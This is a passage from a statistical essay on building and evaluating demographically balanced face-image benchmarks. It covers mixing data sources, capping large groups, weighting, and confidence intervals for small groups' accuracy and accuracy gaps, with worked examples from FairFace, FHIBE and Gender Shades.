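Merging existing datasets is the cheapest way to get a very large number of images, but the group proportions then depend on those of the source datasets. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) combines 400,885 real faces from six datasets with 1,245,660 generated or manipulated ones, to test software that tells the two apart. Gender is roughly balanced, but half the images show people labelled as aged 25 to 44, and two-thirds have skin tone 5 or 6 on the ten-point Monk scale. Tones 1 to 3 together make up only 0.97%.

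Ezeakunne and colleagues divided images by gender and by light, medium or dark skin to get six groups. In the training split, the largest group, women with medium skin, has about 485,000 images, more than 105 times as many as the smallest, men with light skin, which has about 4,600.

The shortage of light skin is odd, because the real faces come partly from IMDb and Wikipedia, and celebrity datasets usually contain a large majority of White people. The labelling method may be partly responsible. Lin and colleagues' software finds the skin in a photograph, takes its most common colour and assigns the nearest Monk tone. Shadows and indoor lighting could easily cause a light face to be labelled as a medium tone. If so, many of the missing light-skinned men are in the dataset under the wrong label, and collecting more photographs would not be the right remedy.

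Despite this ratio, even the smallest group is large enough to estimate accuracy fairly precisely. AI-Face's test split is about a quarter the size of its training split. If both have the same group proportions, the smallest test group has about 1,150 images. If those images are independent and accuracy is 90%, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points.

The groups in AI-Face also differ in age. Ezeakunne and colleagues found that children make up between 1.3% and 9.2% of a group, and middle-aged people between 10.7% and 35.5%. A detector that does badly on children will therefore seem to do badly on whichever gender and skin-tone group has the highest proportion of children.

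### When a second source fills the gaps

A benchmark builder who has too few older women in one collection may add some from another. The group then has enough images, but they may differ from the other groups' in resolution, lighting, pose or age of the camera. FairFace accepts faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels, while FHIBE requires eight-megapixel cameras and rejects most blurred pictures. If one group's images come mainly from a source like FairFace and another's mainly from a source like FHIBE, a tester can't tell whether an accuracy gap is due to the people or the photographs, a problem statisticians call confounding.

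The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* shows how large the effect can be. It reports the average recall of RetinaFace, a face detector, on FHIBE and on WIDER FACE, an older benchmark of web photographs. Average recall is the share of faces found, averaged over a range of thresholds from lenient to strict.

| Source of images | Women | Men | Women's lead |
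|---|---|---|---|
| WIDER FACE | 74% | 69% | 5 points |
| FHIBE | 81% | 79% | 2 points |

Both datasets show a small lead for women. With the same software and the same groups, a benchmark that took its women from FHIBE and its men from WIDER FACE would show women leading by 12 points, and one that swapped the sources would show men leading by 5 points.

Differences in the photographs can reverse a finding even when each benchmark has a single source. Xiang and colleagues tested software that detects whole people rather than faces, and it did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET. They found that performance depended on pose, whether people were hugging, the shape of the image and how much of the body was visible. When they limited one detector's test to images showing most of the body, the differences by skin tone were no longer statistically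 significant. This makes differences in the photographs a strong candidate explanation for the conflicting results, but skin tone may still have an effect, because a smaller sample also makes significance harder to reach.

The size of the distortion is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose software is *d* points less accurate on a second source than on the first, for everyone. If a share *q*₁ of one group's images and *q*₂ of the other's come from the second source, the measured gap is wrong by

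*d* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

Suppose *d* is 8 points, and the second source supplies 90% of the images of older women and 10% of the images of younger women. Software that is equally good on both groups will show a gap of 6.4 points on average. With 1,000 independent images per group and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points, so this false gap would look like solid evidence of a real difference. Adding images in the same proportions would make the evidence look stronger, because the standard error would shrink while the gap remained.

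BalancedFace is a recent dataset with this risk. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) built it by combining FairFace with UTKFace and adding images from other public datasets where they thought ages or races were missing. UTKFace itself combines images from the web with two older datasets, one of them of celebrities. Bahiru and colleagues aimed for equal shares across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. That number fits nine age bands, seven races and three genders, but they had no images for the third gender category, "other", which would leave 126 groups with images.

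Bahiru and colleagues do not report how many images in each group came from each source or test whether the source affects accuracy. This matters most for the groups they filled from other sources. They say that FairFace and UTKFace lacked faces aged 0–2, faces over 70 and Southeast Asian faces, which is wrong for FairFace. *MiVOLO* (2023), a paper on estimating age and gender, lists both age ranges among FairFace's nine age bands, and FairFace's training split has 10,795 Southeast Asian faces. Bahiru and colleagues may therefore have taken some images from other sources when FairFace could have supplied them.

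It is also unclear what the added images are. Bahiru and colleagues say the dataset contains only real, unedited images, but also that they balanced it by sampling and augmentation. Augmentation usually means making altered copies, for example by flipping a picture or changing its brightness, which adds images to a small group without adding people.

Bahiru and colleagues mainly found that a gender classifier trained on BalancedFace has smaller gaps than classifiers trained on UTKFace or FairFace. For Black women, the share labelled correctly was 55% with UTKFace, 65% with FairFace and 72% with BalancedFace. Better training data may well explain some of this. But Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset into training and test images, and they give no results for the UTKFace and FairFace classifiers on the youngest and oldest faces, which suggests that they tested each classifier on images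 from its own dataset. If so, the test images changed too, and easier pictures of Black women could produce the same improvement.

A builder can reduce the problem by taking images of the comparison group, as well as the missing group, from the second source. If 200 images of older women come from a new collection, 200 images of younger women should come from it too. The tester can then measure the gap between older and younger women within each source and average the results, so differences between the sources cancel out. This works only if every source contains both groups. If all the older women come from one source and all the younger women from another, no later analysis of the scores can separate the effect of age from the effect of the source. The builder should also publish the number of images per group and source.

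### Consent, privacy law and cost

Builders of web datasets often rely on Creative Commons licences, as Kärkkäinen and Joo did for FairFace. Xiang and colleagues argue that such a licence does not resolve the privacy concerns of the people photographed. Of the 27 datasets they compared with FHIBE, only four mention the subjects' consent, and seven well-known ones have been withdrawn by their creators. A builder who fills rare groups from other people's datasets may lose most of the images in those groups if the source is withdrawn.

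Asking for consent limits how many faces a benchmark can collect and sometimes how it can be used. FHIBE's terms forbid predicting a participant's gender or race from the photographs, so testers can use it to evaluate face detection and verification but not the gender classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru examined. Sony asked for ancestry instead of race, partly because definitions of race vary between countries and privacy law in some countries, including France, restricts the collection of racial data. It also asked participants about disabilities and pregnancy but publishes only totals, so outside testers cannot measure accuracy for those groups. Withholding such labels makes sense for rare combinations, since the only member of a group is easier to identify.

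The photographs for FHIBE cost about $308,500. Sony bought 28,703 of them, at an average of $10.75 each, and kept 10,318, or $30 per usable image. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. By comparison, Xiang and colleagues cite $1.08 per image for GeoDE, a dataset without human subjects.

Bringing people aged 60 and over up to an even share would have taken about 1,700 more images. At $30 each, these would have cost about $51,000, a small part of the total. Older participants would surely have cost more than average to find, perhaps several times more. Even so, the vendors' difficulty in reaching older people probably mattered more than the price of a photograph. A builder with a similar budget could pay vendors more for each person from a scarce group, or recruit through organisations that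 older people already belong to.

Groups can also shrink after publication, because FHIBE's participants may withdraw consent at any time and keep their payment. Sony then issues a new version without their images, tells users to delete the old one, and tries to replace the images it removed. In FHIBE's face-verification test, one withdrawal would remove about 0.1% of the 895 people aged 18 to 29, but 9% of the 11 people with ancestry in Oceania. Accuracy for the Oceania group could therefore change noticeably between versions even if the software did not.

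## Capping large groups, and what balance does for precision

A builder who can't find more images of a scarce group can still make a benchmark more even by capping the large groups. A cap adds no information about the scarce group, so it doesn't make an accuracy gap easier to measure. Caps are more useful for training classifiers and saving money.

### A cap of 640 on FairFace

Krug and Stober used FairFace's training split to study three image-recognition networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. The networks had learned to recognise animals and everyday objects by training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Krug and Stober wanted to know whether the networks' activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an image, nevertheless differ by race, age and gender.

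The 126 groups ranged from 22 to 2,972 images, a ratio of 135. Krug and Stober capped each group at 640 randomly chosen images, which cut the ratio to 29. Young adults lost the most images. The 14 groups aged 20 to 29 had 25,598 images and could keep at most 8,960, so at least 65% of them were removed. The groups over 70 lost none. They had 842 images in total and at least 22 each, so none could have exceeded 556, which is below the cap.

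Krug and Stober averaged the activations over each capped group, then subtracted the average over all the images to see what was distinctive about the group. Without a cap, the overall average would be weighted heavily towards young adults. It is still weighted towards them with the cap, because White women in their twenties count 29 times as much as Middle Eastern women over 70. Giving each of the 126 group averages equal weight would have removed the imbalance without dropping any images, but the result would depend more on the noisy averages of the smallest groups.

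In a second experiment, which used smaller groups, Krug and Stober trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict an image's group from one layer's activations. If a probe succeeds on new images, the layer must contain information about the groups. They took up to 128 random images per group and used 90% for training and 10% for checking. A group of 128 gives 115 training images and 13 for checking. The 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70 give about 20 and 2, so the probe's accuracy on new images from that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

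In the middle layers, the probes did well on the training images but much worse on the others. They had enough weights to memorise the training images. In one early layer of ResNet50, even after Krug and Stober shrank the activations, a probe had about 2 million weights to fit with at most 14,490 training images. Krug and Stober conclude, largely from the average activations, that the networks encode age more strongly than race or gender.

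They also list the ten most frequent errors of one probe per network. Each is a specific confusion, such as placing Indian men in their sixties among Indian men over 70. All of them are errors on training images, and the tables give percentages without counts. Since no group had more than 115 training images, only a few counts fit each percentage:

| Network | True group | Error rate | Smallest count that fits |
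|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Indian men, 60–69 | 15.65% | 18 of 115 |
| VGG16 | Latino men, over 70 | 13.04% | 3 of 23 |
| InceptionV3 | East Asian men, over 70 | 5.13% | 2 of 39 |
| ResNet50 | Latino men, 40–49 | 3.48% | 4 of 115 |
| InceptionV3 | Latino women, over 70 | 2.04% | 1 of 49 |
| InceptionV3 | Indian men, over 70 | 1.85% | 1 of 54 |

These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, and some multiples also fit (5.13% could be 4 of 78), but several of the "frequent errors" probably involve only a handful of photographs. With 15,750 possible confusions between one group and another, a few will occur two or three times by chance. Krug and Stober draw attention to the label "Latino man in his forties", which accounts for five of InceptionV3's ten listed errors. Two of those five may involve only one photograph each. Together, the five are consistent with about 18 photographs, so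 the pattern may be real, but each row alone is very weak evidence about the groups in it.

### What a cap does to the standard error

If the true accuracy is 90% in each group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.09/*n*₁ + 0.09/*n*₂). A cap can only make one or both of the sizes smaller, so it can never reduce the standard error. How much it increases it depends on the smaller group:

| Images in the two groups | Standard error, no cap | Standard error, cap of 640 |
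|---|---|---|
| 22 and 2,972 | 6.42 points | 6.51 points |
| 160 and 2,972 | 2.43 points | 2.65 points |
| 640 and 2,972 | 1.31 points | 1.68 points |
| 2,972 and 2,972 | 0.78 points | 1.68 points |

When the small group has only 22 images, the cap doesn't help and does little harm, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from those 22. When both groups are large, the cap more than doubles the standard error of the gap. A true gap of 3 points between two groups of 2,972 would be almost four standard errors wide with all the images but less than two after capping, so the cap would discard much of the evidence for it.

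### Balance under a fixed budget

Balancing the groups improves precision when the builder can choose how to divide a fixed number of images. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 images, split between two groups. With 500 in each, the standard error of the gap is 1.9 points. With 950 and 50, it is 4.4 points, the same as with 95 images in each group. The balanced test is more precise because it has 450 more images of the scarce group. If the builder already has 950 and 50 images, capping the large group at 50 balances the groups but raises the standard error from 4.4 to 6.0 points.

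*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that estimates of an accuracy gap are most precise when each group's size is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equal numbers are not always the best split. For accuracy, this standard deviation is √(*p*(1−*p*)), which is larger the closer accuracy is to 50%. If the software is right on 95% of one group and 70% of the other, the best split of 1,000 images gives the second group 678. The standard error of the gap is then 2.14 points, against 2.27 with equal numbers. The gain is small and requires guessing the accuracies before the test. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the guess on a pilot study or an earlier audit, but a builder with neither loses little by choosing equal numbers.

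The best split also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. For overall accuracy in a population, the classical rule, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) sets out, is to sample each group in proportion to its population size multiplied by its standard deviation. Common groups therefore get more images. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that equal allocation can spend too much on small groups and too little where most of the items are. Here is the trade-off for 1,000 images when group A makes up 95% of the people using the software, group B makes up 5%, and accuracy is 90% for both:

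| Images of A and B | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1.90 points | 1.28 points |
| 800 and 200 | 2.37 points | 1.01 points |
| 900 and 100 | 3.16 points | 0.96 points |
| 950 and 50 | 4.35 points | 0.95 points |

A builder who needs both the overall accuracy and the gap would do well with 800 and 200. The overall figure is almost as precise as it can be, and the gap is much more precise than with a proportional sample. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) finds that sampling separately within groups of similar items can greatly reduce the labelling needed to estimate a vision model's overall accuracy. Its groups come from the model's own predictions, though, so the savings don't carry over directly to demographic groups.

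### Capping for training, weighting for testing

The best argument for a cap comes from training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so large groups influence the classifier more than small ones. To correct this, the builder can drop the surplus images from large groups, or keep every image and give those from small groups more weight. Weighting seems better because it discards no images, and *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) confirms that it uses the data more efficiently in models with few parameters.

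Weighting often fails in very large models, because a model with enough parameters to fit every training image has almost no training error left to weight. Dropping images can still help, because it changes what the model learns from. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared the two methods on CelebA, classifying hair as blond or not. A large model trained on a reduced set had an error rate of 15.1% on its worst group, while a smaller model trained with weights had 25.6%. Average error was about 11% for both. The two models also differed in size, but the paper found that, within large models, adding parameters helped the worst group with dropping and hurt it with weighting.

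*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) recommends trying the reduced set first, since training is faster and more stable in long runs. Its best weighted model on CelebA stopped so early that it had been trained on only 44% of the large group's images on average, much as if the group had been capped. Limiting the large groups makes sense for Krug and Stober's probes, which have far more weights than training images.

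A badly placed cap can hurt the groups it should protect. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) gives an example from Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Land birds are the larger class, but land birds over water are rare. Randomly removing pictures from the whole class discarded some of those rare ones and lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group. Balancing FairFace by race alone would cause the same problem. Reducing the 16,527 White faces to 9,216, the number of Middle Eastern faces, would remove about 44% of the already scarce images of White people over 70. Capping each intersectional group separately avoids this.

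Weighting can also cause harm. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated predictions of a medical condition for two groups, using a common scheme that weights the training data so that group and outcome look unrelated. When the smaller group had the higher rate of the condition, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. The two groups' miss rates moved closer together, but roughly three-quarters of that change came from the rise in the smaller group's miss rate. Overall accuracy barely changed. This harm comes from weighting by outcome as well as group, so giving each group equal influence need not cause it.

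The effect of balanced training data is hard to predict in general. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied each subgroup's share of the training data and found that existing explanations, such as the idea that under-represented subgroups gain from a larger share, did not reliably predict the results. Comparisons of training sets should at least keep total sizes equal, so that a model does not score higher simply because it was trained on more images. Moussi and colleagues did this for WIDER-FAIR, and also used one test set throughout and averaged three training runs.

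The software isn't trained on the test images, so a large group can't distort its behaviour. The tester can compute each group's accuracy from all its images and then combine the results with any weights. The main remaining reason to drop test images is to reduce computation. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of people and asked whether each person looked brave, snobbish and so on. Each image needed 500 questions, so their 5,010 images required 2.5 million prompts. FairFace's training split alone would have required 43 million.

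Malik and colleagues drew 3,570 of their images evenly from FairFace, or 51 for each of 70 groups. They left out people under 20 and over 70 on ethical grounds, so the scarcest groups did not limit the number per group. Their bias score counts the traits on which groups differ significantly. More images make a difference of a given size more likely to be significant, so scores from sets with different caps are not comparable.

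A cap saves less on human labelling than on prompts. The builder has to know which group a face belongs to before deciding whether to drop it, so FairFace's race, age and gender labels would have cost the same with or without a cap. A cap saves on labelling done after that, such as marking the exact outline of each face.

### Choosing the cap

Epidemiologists face a similar choice when they compare patients with healthy people, called controls, who are much easier to find. Their rule of thumb is that more than four controls per patient adds little. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, give a formula for the gain. With *J* controls per patient, the smallest detectable effect is lower than with one control per patient by about

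1 − √( (*J* + 1) / 2*J* )

This gives 20.9% for 4 controls, 25.8% for 10 and 28.6% for 50, and the figure never exceeds 29.3%. The same formula applies to the standard error of an accuracy gap when both groups have similar accuracy. For a group of 22 images, the standard error is 9.0 points with a comparison group of 22 images, 7.2 with 88, 6.7 with 220 and 6.4 with 2,972.

By this rule, a cap of 88 would be enough for comparisons with FairFace's smallest group, but it would make comparisons between groups with hundreds of images much less precise. The cap should depend on the largest group that will be the smaller one in an important comparison. If that group has 300 images, the rule gives a cap of 1,200. With a cap of 640, the standard error would be about 8% higher than with 1,200.

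Katki and colleagues point out that the rule of four assumes the usual 5% significance threshold. If a test with equal groups would detect a gap 20% of the time at that threshold, their formula puts the chance of detection at 29% with four times as many images in the large group and 35% with unlimited images. A tester who compares one group with 125 others might divide the threshold by 125 to limit false alarms. For a gap that equal groups would detect 20% of the time under this stricter threshold, the figures are 45% and 61%. Going beyond four times as many images can therefore add up to 16 percentage points, compared with 6 at the 5% threshold.

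Following the rule can mean missing many findings when the significance threshold is strict. Lu, Thygesen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of control selection strategies on GWAS results*, looked for regions of the genome linked to prostate cancer in 15,250 patients and 208,128 other men. They found 60 regions using all the controls, but only 43 using a random sample of four controls per patient. By Katki and colleagues' reasoning, the cap should have raised the standard errors by only about 8%, so many of the regions must have been close to the threshold of 5 in 100 million.

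If every group is compared with the same reference group, that group should be exempt from the cap, because its sampling error affects every comparison. If the total sample size is fixed and all groups have equal accuracy, 125 comparisons are most precise on average when the reference group is √125, or about 11, times as large as each of the others.

The builder can also choose which images to keep. Lu and colleagues selected controls who resembled the patients in age, recruitment centre and genetic background. They again found 43 regions, but the leading genetic variant was the same as in the full analysis in 30 of them, compared with 24 for the random sample. For faces, a builder could keep the images of younger women that best match those of older women in resolution, pose and lighting. Moussi and colleagues similarly arranged their test set so that difficulty had the same distribution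 in every group. Matching makes an accuracy gap easier to interpret, but the remaining images no longer represent the large group as a whole.

Weighting can have much the same effect without dropping any data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares a model's performance on a subgroup with its performance on the whole population, weighted to resemble the subgroup. If the gap disappears after weighting, the difference in characteristics may account for it.

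### Repeating the random draw

A capped result depends partly on which images survive. Suppose software is right on 90% of a group's 2,972 images. Accuracy on a random 640 of them will typically differ from 90% by about 1.05 points. The formula is the usual one with a correction for having sampled a large part of the group:

√( *p*(1−*p*)/*C* × (1 − *C*/*N*) )

where *N* is the original group size and *C* is the cap.

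Results can depend on which controls are drawn. Lu and colleagues redrew their controls ten times and repeated the analysis on one chromosome. Their main analyses had found two regions there, but three of the ten redraws found a third. They suspected a false positive because the third region did not match any signal in a much larger study. A researcher who had made only one of those three draws might have reported it as a discovery.

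For a simple accuracy figure, however, averaging repeated draws is an indirect way of using all the data. The standard error is 1.19 points for one capped sample of 640 images, 0.64 for the average of ten such samples, and 0.55 for the full 2,972 images. Repetition is more useful when each draw involves new training, as with Krug and Stober's probes.

The spread across draws understates the uncertainty in the gap. All 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70 are in every capped sample, so redrawing the large group captures none of the uncertainty that comes from them. The measured gap would vary by about 1 point from draw to draw, while its standard error is 6.5 points. For a probe, changing which images are held back for checking helps more than redrawing the large group. With ten different splits, each of the 22 images can be held back once, so the tester gets 22 results on images the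 probe was not trained on, instead of 2.

Builders usually make a random draw repeatable by publishing its seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (2018) used statistical tests of balance to select seed 42, which gave subsets with nearly identical age distributions. This is reasonable because the choice depends only on the labels, whereas choosing a seed after seeing the accuracy results would let the builder pick one that gives a flattering gap. The surplus images are also worth publishing, along with a list of the images in the capped set, so that other testers can use the full collection.

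### Overall accuracy on a capped set

A capped benchmark has a mix of people that the builder created, so its overall accuracy usually differs from accuracy in use. Suppose software is right on 95% of 2,972 younger women and 70% of 22 older women. The overall figure depends on the weights:

| Weighting | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,994 images count equally | 94.8% |
| Younger women capped at 640 | 94.2% |
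| A shop where 20% of these customers are older women | 90.0% |
| The two groups count equally | 82.5% |

The cap barely changes the result, because younger women still outnumber older women by 29 to 1. Someone who wants the two groups to count equally should average the two accuracies, and the shop should weight them by its own customer mix. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) checks for the effect of such imbalance by testing whether a pooled score behaves more like the largest subgroup's score than the smallest's.

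Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) faced the same problem in *Who Gets Counted?*, which tests software that predicts race from names. Their sample of North Carolina voters had 5,000 people in each of the White, Black and Hispanic categories and 2,998 in the Asian category, so its racial mix differed from that of the state's voters. They note that their estimates describe the sample, and they separately report accuracy weighted to the US census. A buyer choosing a tool for the general population would need the weighted figures.

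Weights that differ greatly from the mix of images make the overall figure less precise. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give the same precision, is roughly 490 for the shop and 87 for equal weights, out of 2,994 images. *proxymate* (2026) uses it to check whether weighted results are stable. When the mismatch is too severe, the paper recommends collecting labels for the missing cases or narrowing the population the result describes. Weighting cannot make up for a group with no images.

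## Error margins for one group and for the gap between two

Suppose the software is right on 20 of the 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70. Its measured accuracy on the group is 91%, with a standard error of 6.1 points. Testers usually turn such a result into a 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true accuracy 95% of the time. The textbook method works badly when a group is small or the software makes few errors, and per-group tests of good software often meet both conditions.

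### Three intervals for one group

The textbook method is the Wald interval. It takes the measured accuracy, written *p̂*, and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction, because 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √( *p̂*(1−*p̂*) / *n* )

For a group with 20 of 22 images classified correctly, this formula gives an interval of 78.9% to 102.9%. The upper end is easy to cut off at 100%. The lower end is a bigger problem, because it is too high and readers are unlikely to notice. The formula computes the standard error from the measured accuracy, so a group whose accuracy is high by luck also gets a small standard error. If the software is right on all 22 images, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

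The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate for the true accuracy instead. It keeps every value *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured accuracy. The two ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation. With *x* correct answers out of *n*, they are

( *x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √( *x*(*n*−*x*)/*n* + 0.96 ) ) / ( *n* + 3.84 )

For 20 correct answers out of 22, the interval is 72.2% to 97.5%. Its midpoint is 84.8%, below the observed accuracy of 90.9%, because the method in effect adds almost two correct answers and almost two errors to the data. The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut that adds two of each and then applies the Wald formula. With the resulting 22 out of 26, it gives 70.7% to 98.5%, which is close enough for a calculation on paper.

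The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of each count instead of the normal curve. For an observed count of 20 correct answers, its lower end is the true accuracy at which 20 or more correct answers would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the true accuracy at which 20 or fewer would. The interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

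| Correct answers | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 22 | 78.9% to 102.9% | 72.2% to 97.5% | 70.8% to 98.9% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 576 of 640 | 87.7% to 92.3% | 87.4% to 92.1% | 87.4% to 92.2% |
| 2,675 of 2,972 | 88.9% to 91.1% | 88.9% to 91.0% | 88.9% to 91.1% |

At this accuracy, the choice of method hardly matters with 640 or more images. With 22 images, the Wald interval excludes true accuracies between 72% and 79% that are consistent with the data.

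Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, examined how often these intervals contain the true value. For 40 items or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Bayesian Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, they find little difference between these two and Agresti–Coull, which they prefer because it is simple. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not need its guarantee. A regulator might need that guarantee, but Wilson is the sensible default for most benchmark tables.

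The Wald interval is less reliable than its popularity suggests. With a group of 22 images and a true accuracy of 95%, the software makes no errors in 32% of samples, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, which misses the true accuracy. Across all samples, the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true accuracy 67% of the time, compared with 98% for the Wilson interval.

More images usually make the Wald interval more reliable, but the improvement isn't steady. Brown and colleagues give the case of a true error rate of 0.5%, where the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. This happens because the interval from a sample with one error just reaches 0.5% at 591 items and just misses it at 592, and about 15% of samples have exactly one error. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when a tester can expect at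 least five errors and five correct answers. Brown and colleagues show that even under this rule, the share of intervals containing the true rate can drop to 87.5% in very large samples.

### Groups with no errors

Good software often makes no errors at all on a small group, and a report may then print "100%" with no margin. The data still allow some errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1−*e*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

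*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system makes no errors on n images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For a perfect score on 22 images, the rule gives a limit of 14%, and the exact formula gives 12.7%. The limit falls to 3% for 100 images and 0.5% for 640.

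The rule puts the whole 5% on one side, since an error rate can't be below zero. A two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% on that side, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7 and raises the limit for 22 images to 15.4%. Both conventions are acceptable, but figures from one shouldn't be compared with figures from the other.

The rule also gives the number of images a tester needs. To show that the software's error rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 images if the software makes no mistakes and about 475 if it makes one.

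### An interval for the gap

The usual interval for an accuracy gap is also a Wald interval, the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error, and it has the same fault. Suppose the software is right on all 22 images of older women and on 2,675 of 2,972 images of younger women, a gap of 10 points. Because measured accuracy for the older women is 100%, their images add nothing to the standard error, which is 0.55 points. The resulting interval of 8.9 to 11.1 points is far too narrow when one group has only 22 images.

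A better method builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. Let group 1 have measured accuracy *p̂*₁ and Wilson limits *l*₁ and *u*₁, and group 2 likewise. The limits for the gap *p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂ are

lower: (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂) − √( (*p̂*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p̂*₂)² )

upper: (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂) + √( (*u*₁ − *p̂*₁)² + (*p̂*₂ − *l*₂)² )

The lower limit combines how far group 1's true accuracy might be below its measured accuracy with how far group 2's might be above. In the example, the older women could be anywhere from 5 points behind to 11 points ahead. The gap intervals below use this method unless otherwise noted.

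### The smallest detectable gap

An interval describes a completed test. The usual measure of what a planned test could find is the smallest detectable gap, which is the smallest true gap that the test would find with a stated probability, here 80%.

The tester will report a gap if the measured one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over repeated samples the measured gap varies around the true gap, δ, in a roughly normal curve. Half of the results fall below δ, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would go unreported half the time. To be reported 80% of the time it has to lie further out. On a normal curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the middle, so δ must exceed the reporting threshold by 0.84 standard errors:

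δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

Substituting the standard error for two groups of *n* images each and solving for *n* gives the required group size:

*n* = 7.85 × ( *p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂) ) / δ²

Here are the sizes if the better group has 90% accuracy. The last column is for a small group compared with one so large that its own error is negligible.

| True gap | Images in each of two equal groups | Images in the small group, if the other is huge |
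|---|---|---|
| 10 points (90% and 80%) | 197 | 126 |
| 5 points (90% and 85%) | 683 | 401 |
| 1 point (90% and 89%) | 14,749 | 7,685 |

The number of images needed depends on the square of the gap, so detecting a gap a tenth as large takes roughly 75 times as many images. Almost none of the intersectional groups in the benchmarks described so far have enough images to detect a one-point gap, unless accuracy is very high. Detecting a gap between 99% and 98% takes fewer images, 2,316 per group, because scores vary less near 100%. A drop from 99% to 98% also doubles the number of errors, so it may matter more to the people affected than a drop from 90% to 89%.

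Solving the same formula for the gap gives the smallest accuracy gap that existing groups are large enough to detect. The calculation again assumes 90% accuracy in the comparison group and lower accuracy in the group of interest.

| Images in the group | Smallest detectable gap, equal comparison group | Smallest detectable gap, comparison group of 2,972 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 35 points | 29 points |
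| 100 | 15 points | 12 points |
| 640 | 5.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 2,972 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |

The figures for 22 images are rough because the normal approximation is poor at that size. Still, accuracy on FairFace's smallest group would have to fall to around 60% before a test could be expected to detect the gap.

When a small group shows a significant accuracy gap, the measured gap is usually larger than the true one. Suppose true accuracy is 80% on the older women, and the software scores 90% on the 2,972 younger ones. By the ordinary Wald test, the older women's deficit is significant only if the software makes at least 7 errors on their 22 images, which happens 13% of the time. Seven errors put measured accuracy at 68%, so any significant deficit will be at least 22 points, more than twice the true 10 points. A second test would probably find a smaller gap, and a vendor might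 then present the difference as an improvement.

### *Gender Shades* with error margins

*Gender Shades* is the best-known test of this kind, and its main text reports error rates without error margins. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru submitted 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament to gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each person appears only once, so the images are closer to independent than those in most benchmarks. The published percentages work out to four groups of about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

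*How well do the softwares do?* also recovers the number of errors, by assuming that each percentage, applied to the right total, must give a whole number. This works almost perfectly for IBM's classifier. An error rate of 34.7% on darker-skinned women means 94 errors, and 0.3% on lighter-skinned men means one.

The group size is the right denominator for the error rates in the published table, although the paper's definition implies a different one. Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that are not women. But the numbers add up only if the error rate is the share of each group's own faces that the software got wrong. The labels of the table's rows for positive predictive value and true positive rate also seem to be swapped. With 94 errors on darker-skinned women and 38 on darker-skinned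 men, 82.3% of the darker faces that IBM's software labelled female are women, but the table gives 82.3% as the true positive rate.

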